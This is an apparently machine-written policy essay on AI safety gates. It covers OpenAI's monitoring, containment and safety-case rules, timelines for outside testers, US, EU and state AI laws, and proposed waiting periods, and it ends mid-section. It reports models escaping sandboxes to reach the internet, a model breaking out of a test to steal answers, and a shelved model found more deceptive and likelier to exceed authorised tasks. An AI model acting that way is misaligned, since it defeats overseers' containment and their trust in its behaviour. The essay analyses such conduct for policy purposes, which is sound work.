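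OpenAI also changed its rule for alarms. If monitoring suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. In June, staff had let an evaluation continue after an alarm. The new rule is useful because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run a model.

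The pause was a real setback for OpenAI, but the company chose how long it lasted and what it covered. The published statement gives no measurable standard for restarting the largest run, only "more evidence of alignment." The security requirements are easier to check because someone can try to break out of the new environment.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to reach the Critical level. It could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required stronger safeguards at this level but did not prohibit release, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

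### September: a written case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is for these documents to amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

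The documents have to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it watches for trouble. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the training team has to look, for example, for faulty exercises that reward cheating and for signs that the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. It also has to keep unalterable records of the model's actions.

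Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The final reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training is supposed to pause automatically.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea because a single doubtful reviewer can stop a run, whereas FAA managers overrode their technical staff's concerns before the SpaceShipTwo crash. But all the reviewers work for the company, and it is unclear how often they would stop a run that their colleagues had spent months preparing. The guidelines try to reduce the pressure to approve runs by making safety part of the responsible leaders' performance reviews.

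There was some reason to worry about the pressure to release models quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised security concerns months before the July incident, and that executives told them tests had to move quickly so models would come out on time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes the resignation of David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches. Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

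OpenAI published the guidelines while it was still introducing them, and by then it had already stopped training again. On September 20, a model working on a search exercise found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. That seems slow given the 30-minute rule from August. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

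In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them before it resumed frontier training. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. This test is better than most early tests because it measures the danger directly, but it can find only the routes the models try.

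### The release that OpenAI shelved

Also on September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

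This is the clearest case of a binding check among OpenAI's decisions that year. The company held back a finished model even though it had set a date and faced competitors. The decision also concerned the model's behavior. Earlier frameworks had concentrated on what a model could do, so a model that behaved badly could have passed if its abilities were acceptable.

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October report for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model in the same generation. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A later model may pass tests because it behaves better or because it has become better at recognising them, so a developer that keeps testing models until one passes should also check how that model behaves in real use.

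The case shows that late gates are still worth having, as the calculation with two gates suggested.

### November: different safeguards for each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

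During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models train without internet access behind several layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. A central system called Control Room can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

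OpenAI gives several reasons for being stricter here than after release. A model in training may not have finished its safety training and may take huge numbers of actions that nobody reads individually. Research can also involve much larger groups of models than ordinary customers use. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem.

Internal deployment begins when staff can use the model outside containment. The model may then have access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of past programming work to see how the new model would have acted. OpenAI also applies the same filters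 against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for public users, and it monitors everything the model does.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on the model's safeguards, and reviews the alarms from internal use. Outsiders also test its most capable models before release. After release, investigators look for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would.

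The order makes sense because engineers can test the containment around a model before tests of its behaviour are very informative. Once staff need the model for real work, the company has to loosen the containment and rely much more on behavioural tests that nobody has shown to be valid. The review for internal use may therefore be the hardest of the three to get right.

### How long outside testers get

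Outside testers traditionally came in near the end of a model's development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) that such tests helped confirm its safety claims and guard against blind spots. Whether the tests can do this depends partly on how much time the testers have.

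The writer miclchen used an AI model to collect the published figures up to April 2026 for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. This is a selection of those figures.

| Model | Release | Tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
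| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 working days before release, but its work took only three weeks, and the other periods in the table are shorter. The figures don't show a clear trend, because companies often publish no duration and the tests differ in size. Testers may also have had a different version from the one released to the public.

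A short testing period can be enough for a standard set of questions, but it is a problem when the first results raise new ones. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. The model was released on schedule, but the release would have been delayed if a formal assessment had been required.

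### Assessors inside the company

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to what employees have. The plan looked uncertain by early October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust".

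In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders within the norms of their jobs. They asked OpenAI not to use the firings as an excuse to abandon the outside assessors, and feared that employees would now avoid raising concerns. The dispute is hard to judge from outside, but the worry about employees matters for any assessor, who may learn more from a frank conversation than from a test.

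OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They will examine the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

Assessors who work inside the company should have more time, since they can follow a model well before its release. They may also see how staff handled an alarm, which a tester with only the finished model cannot. But the September guidelines give the vetoes to OpenAI's own leaders. The assessors' main power will likely come from what they can publish, and they will depend on the company for access.

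### What safety engineers object to

Britain's nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers took them up much later. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed ways to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example because it lacks the ability or because strong controls would stop it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them in future regulation.

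*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the AI version of the safety case leaves out much of what made the original useful. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a project and keep revising it until the system retires. It records the hazards they identified and what they changed because of them. AI companies mostly use safety cases to decide whether a finished model is safe to release, and they conclude that it is if tests find nothing seriously wrong. The paper compares this with declaring an aircraft engine safe because it did not fail in tests, without considering the decisions that made failure unlikely.

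Once an AI model exists, a safety case can mostly lead only to rejecting it or recommending more safeguards. Before training, the developer could change the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons. It could also consider the risks of a new architecture before building it, such as one that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

They also object to making a separate case for one part of training, because choices in one part affect the risks in another. They disagree with a suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think these arguments may matter more for more capable systems, because the safety of a powerful and poorly understood model depends more on the care of the people around it, and Robinson's resignation fits that view.

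Clymer and colleagues had acknowledged that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. OpenAI's September guidelines move in that direction by calling for evidence on the data, the rewards and the computers before a training run continues. But they apply to reinforcement learning, which starts from an existing base model, and many of the choices the engineers care about are made earlier.

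The companies' main reply is that their methods are still developing. OpenAI says it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed, and it expects its guidelines to change as it learns. This is a good reason not to demand precise probabilities of failure, and setting a standard too early could lock in poor tests. It is a weaker reason for starting the safety argument late, because a company can write down why it chose a design, and which safer one it rejected, without knowing how to prove the result safe.

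*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond agreed limits on ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not settled the exact limit or what a developer would have to do to pass. Korbak and colleagues say that frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor. The timing of the check will matter as much as the pass mark, because engineers can still choose an architecture whose reasoning people can follow if the check comes before the company commits to one, whereas a check after training may force the company to throw away a very expensive model.

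## What AI laws require, and at which moment

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of these checks themselves, and either company can change its own rules. By the end of 2026, laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union covered some of the same checks. These laws mostly require companies to write documents and publish them or send them to officials. Only the EU's law clearly lets officials order a dangerous model off the market.

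### Duties by trigger

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025). Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

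The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, at 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act.

| Trigger | Duty | Source | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ calculations, or of learning that the model will | EU AI Act | No, it only informs |
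| Training, use and release | Continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable | EU code | Yes, but the company decides |
| Internal deployment | Explain in a published framework how the company reviews safeguards before extensive internal use | California | Only if the framework itself promises a stop |
| Release | Publish a report with summaries of the risk assessments and any outside testing | California | No, it only informs |
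| Release | Send the EU's AI Office a report on risks and safeguards | EU code | No, it only informs |
| Fixed date | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California; New York also requires periodic reports | No, it only informs |
| Fixed date | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Illinois | No, it only informs |
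| Incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California | No, it only informs |
| Incident | Report within 72 hours | New York | No, it only informs |
| Incident | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU code | No, it only informs |
| Any time after release | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the Commission requires it | EU AI Act | Yes |

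The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports the Illinois audit.

California law imposes no duty that begins when a developer starts training a particular model. The developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the first public report on a specific model is due only at release. The developer may publish the report and the model together, so nobody outside has to see the report in advance. Letting an outside tester evaluate a model doesn't count as release, so a model could break into other companies' systems during testing before its developer had to publish any report on it.

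### When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

California's law sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 instead requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing the model without them breaks the law. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

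This makes a company's promises only slightly more serious. For the smallest company covered by the rule, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training. Companies also have a perverse incentive to promise little, because that leaves them less to violate. Because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what 12 of them actually commit companies to do.

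ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits should reduce that dependence, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may not judge whether the framework was good.

SB 53's defenders see it as a way to collect evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving officials ways to check their claims. The report also accepts that the law should not be the final policy. This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, provided that the evidence reaches the state.

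California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

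Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in and the economic damage was small, so only the deception category could plausibly apply. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that escapes a test environment to steal the answers has deceived its developer. One of the most informative accidents of the law's first year could therefore go unreported, even though the law is meant to gather evidence. The EU's code covers theft better, because a company that has signed it must report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

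### Voluntary federal tests and one compulsory stop

The US federal government chose a voluntary scheme. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reports that OpenAI agreed to take part that week. By early August the White House had finished a framework for testing, before wider release, how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them. Only weeks earlier, models had broken into real companies' systems during testing, so a test before release would have come too late to prevent those break-ins.

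For a while, the US administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It had reversed that request by October 11, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request made little sense as safety policy, because the institute had years of experience with these tests and American officials could have had its results for free. On October 9 the administration's AI task force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which was a step away from purely voluntary rules.

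The government did stop two released models that June, but it used trade law. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limited some of Fable 5's cybersecurity work. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received a detailed written case. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

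The episode shows that officials can already stop a model in an emergency without a new law. But export controls depend on who uses a model, not on how dangerous it is, and here a concern about certain hacking tasks led to every customer losing access for 18 days. With a power designed for AI, officials could at least specify which test a model had failed and what its developer had to fix.

### Proposals for a power to block

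Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power two days before the export order. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He had previously supported only transparency laws, because the risks were still too vague to write good rules about. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models had become at finding security flaws.

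His proposal would require outside testing of the largest models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He names the FAA as an example.

Anthropic's own plan, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), is less like aviation in its details. It offers governments several options. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Under some versions, the agency would have to ask a court for these penalties and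 could not rely on its own view of the risk.

An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell anything, but under these options a developer could often release a model first. The agency's main threat would be to block the next one, which is serious for a company that depends on frequent releases but does little about a model whose weights anyone can already download. Because the agency's discretion is limited, a lenient evaluator could also leave it powerless. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The plan does treat missing evidence as a reason to act, whereas California's law only imposes a fine for it.

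By November, Amodei wanted the checks to start earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Companies would also have to give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles concern the speed of development, and one possible rule is a waiting period before a new model may help improve later ones.

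The change fits the evidence from the summer, when the worst harm came before release. It also makes the regulator's job harder, because an official who blocked a training run before it started would be relying on forecasts and security plans rather than test results.

The principles had not become law by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January and had promised to work on AI, but one political scientist told Stanton that the administration would veto any new regulation.

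### When the government's tester is late

OpenAI published a rival plan on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what the plan would need to work. The plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

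Khan argues that an evaluator who cannot refuse permission is not operating a gate. The deadline weakens the scheme further because it matters most when CAISI is overloaded. A draft House bill implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year. Khan expects a greater shortage of expert staff and secure computing facilities than of computing power.

This could happen quickly. Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. If two companies submit models on the same day, the first gets its findings in week six and the second in week 12, but the second can release its model in week eight. Competing companies often release models close together, so the queue would probably be longest when companies were under the most pressure to release.

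The public would lose only the findings, since CAISI could not have blocked the second model. That is a smaller loss than under the US drug law before 1962, which let a company start selling a drug if the regulator did not respond. But the purpose of OpenAI's scheme is to produce findings, and a company that expected bad ones would have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busy.

OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a deadline, because without one a slow or hostile agency could stop a model by doing nothing. Khan also accepts the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and the public. As a compromise, Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. In the example, four more weeks would be enough. The law could also make the agency explain each extension publicly, which would discourage it from using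 extensions as a quiet veto.

Khan identifies another timing problem in OpenAI's plan, which would replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, there would be a period with neither. Anthropic's framework would therefore keep state laws until there is a federal system at least as strong as the one it proposes. In November Amodei went further, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the rules.

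### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, is sceptical of simply copying it for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing plus an official's power to refuse permission based on the results. This power also lets the regulator improve the tests, because companies cannot get around them.

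Drugs suit this system because the molecule in the pharmacy is the same one that patients took in the trials, so a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of people. An AI model can change after approval when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. It isn't obvious which changes make it a new product, or how much an accident with one version reveals about another.

The possible harms of drugs are also fairly familiar. Toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how often it will occur. For AI, experts may be able to name a type of disaster but not estimate its probability, and other types may exist that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI test can miss the important scenario in the same way, and a model may also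 behave better during the test than afterwards.

Finally, the work is spread among many people. One company may train a model, another may modify it, and a third may sell a service based on it without knowing much about how it was made. If the model's weights are public, the regulator may never find out who is using them. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules. Doctors, insurers and courts help drug regulators, but AI has few comparable institutions.

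Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out in 2024 that an unreleased AI model is riskier than a failed drug, because someone could steal the model, whereas a shelved drug usually harms no one. They therefore asked whether a company should need approval for a large training run, or even for operating the data centre. Amodei's November principles partly address this question.

### What could make approval workable

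None of this makes approval impossible, as Carpenter and Ezell say. They expect officials to learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as incident reporting and registration. Better testing methods would also help. Frontier training needs so much computing power that secret projects could be easier to detect, and if only a few companies can afford it, a regulator can watch them all. Drug approval took decades to develop. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but became stricter, so companies' freedom to move does not always lower standards.

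Their main worry about this gradual approach is that the worst disaster might happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it, so waiting for perfect tests is also risky.

Some of the conditions had improved by late 2026. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to test their models directly. Officials should also learn more from California's reports about what happens inside these companies. But Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how close AI is to improving itself without human help. Hacking ability is easier to measure, because testers can give a model real security flaws and see whether it exploits them. If a government wants to start blocking models soon, the best first step is probably to base those decisions on hacking ability and require reports on the risks that nobody can yet measure well.

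Deciding what counts as a new product will be harder. One option is to approve a level of ability for a particular use and require another test when a later version exceeds it. OpenAI's blueprint proposes such thresholds. Small updates would then not need a full review, but someone would still have to notice when an update exceeded the threshold.

### Cost, delay and the advantage of large companies

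Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the experiments, not from the regulator's decision. AI tests are cheaper in one respect, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The largest developers already do much of this testing, so mandatory tests may add only modest costs for them.

Audits and evaluations could be much harder for a smaller company. Khan compares them to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the largest developers. Thresholds based on revenue and spending help by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's plan would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Governments or a common industry fund could also pay for some of the evaluations.

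But a small company can still make a dangerous model, especially if training becomes cheaper or it starts from someone else's weights. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said that further laws might be necessary. Approval is easiest to enforce when a few large companies dominate the industry, but critics of approval fear that outcome. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover dangerous models from small companies too, though a company would need to run some tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

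Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. Amodei himself complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process. If an AI regulator took even one year, the developer would often have replaced the model before the review ended. Users would also go without the model's benefits in the meantime, including tools that find security flaws before criminals do. A workable system therefore needs enough testers to finish in weeks, so CAISI's capacity is again a problem.

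Opponents also worry that delays would let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has time to be careful if it restricts sales of advanced chips to China, blocks remote access to data centres, and stops rivals from stealing or copying its models. This is plausible, but the safety policy would then depend on several other policies working. If they failed, pressure to weaken the tests would grow quickly. Better security for model weights is the safest part of the plan to adopt first, since it protects the public from model theft even if Congress never creates a power to block releases.

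## Waiting periods and fixed reporting dates as alternatives to release tests

Release is a convenient time to impose legal requirements because AI developers already test their models and publish a system card then. A law can also require a company to report on fixed dates, regardless of what it is releasing, or to wait a set period before using a new model in its riskiest work. Neither rule depends on a test that people trust enough to block a model based on its results, so both could suit a young industry.

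### What goes wrong when duties fall at release

The weeks before a model's release are often rushed. If staff have to finish a safety report before the model can go out, they will probably finish it on time and cut corners if necessary. Safety researchers may also have to drop more useful work to help. There are already signs of this pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

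A duty triggered by release also starts after the risks from internal use and theft have begun, and it may encourage staff to treat everything before release as safe.

A duty that applies only when a model is released gives a company one more reason to keep its best model private. This would matter most if AI systems were doing much of the company's research, because its private models could then become far more capable than its released ones without outsiders knowing.

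One option is to move the duty to the start of internal use, as Amodei's November principles would do for risk assessments. That covers the danger better, but staff would rush to finish the paperwork so they could use the model. It's also hard to say when internal use starts if staff try several unfinished versions. And companies will resist publishing details of a model their competitors don't yet know about.

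### Reports every three months

Quarterly reports don't hold up a product's release, so companies have less reason to rush them. The reports could cover an unreleased model if it was much more capable than the company's public models and staff had used it for longer than a set time. The company could publish those details a few months late to avoid revealing its plans. California already requires something similar for internal use, although companies send their summaries to the state.

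The weakness, much as under Anthropic's 2024 policy, is that the March results have to serve as evidence about a model that staff start using in April. Relying on them is reasonable if progress is slow and smooth and the safeguards have a margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within about six months.

Suppose a company takes a month to write each quarterly report. Just before a new one comes out, the latest published evidence is four months old. That fits within a six-month margin at the pace of progress the company planned for, but not if the pace doubles, because four months would then bring as much progress as the company expected in eight.

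*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

| Pace compared with the plan | Progress in four months, at the planned pace | Within a six-month margin? | Longest safe gap between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 months | Yes | 5 months |
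| 1.3 times | 5.2 months | Yes | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | No | 2 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | No | 1 month |

A company could widen its margin instead, but it would then need safeguards for models whose abilities are even harder to forecast. A law that fixes the interval at three months could therefore be out of date within a year or two, so it would be better to let officials shorten the interval when progress speeds up. Outside auditors could also judge whether a company's whole testing schedule is adequate, which no report on a single model would show.

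### Amodei's waiting period

A waiting period deals with the speed of progress more directly. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but thinks developers need to slow down. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by using models to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor could do the same. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

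In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes in full Amodei's proposal to bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

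Häggström, a critic who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates that six more generations of Claude, at 14 days each, would bring only 84 extra days before a catastrophe. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. That objection has some force, since Amodei himself thinks the longer period is the right one to start with. But a wait by only one company may do little to slow the industry, because a competitor with a similar model can keep going.

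### The six-week training delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

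Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That fairly describes how far the delay could set Anthropic back, but we can't infer from it how much later dangerous AI will arrive.

### How much time would a wait buy?

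Two groups have tried to estimate this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down far more than Amodei does, published its results in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran that group's latest model of AI progress for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

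| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
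| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. Each new model has to wait, so the delay accumulates and is larger for later milestones. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about four months, which is within Lifland's range for white-collar work. The two sets of results are consistent, but they come from the same model, so neither independently confirms the other.

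A wait delays a company by less than its own length because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the current model doubles the speed of research and a new one would raise it to 2.5 times. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 150. The missing 30 days' worth takes 12 days at the new speed, so the wait sets the company back 12 days. Häggström's calculation assumes no progress during the wait, which is partly why his 84 days is more than double the 37 that Gould and Bostock found for the same 14-day rule.

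The same reasoning helps explain why the estimated effect of the training delay is so small. Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing other research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even double the estimate would be less than a week.

All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide distributions, and for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only much more capable models, so it would probably gain less time.

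The underlying forecast is also sensitive to its assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a variant in which AI gets better more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will be useful in the real world. That change alone moves the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is several times larger than any delay in the table. Slower improvement would also make the wait less effective, since a company loses little by waiting for a model that would hardly speed up its research.

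Still, it seems clear that both waits would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Lifland supports the 60- to 90-day wait but wants it longer.

### Using the wait for tests

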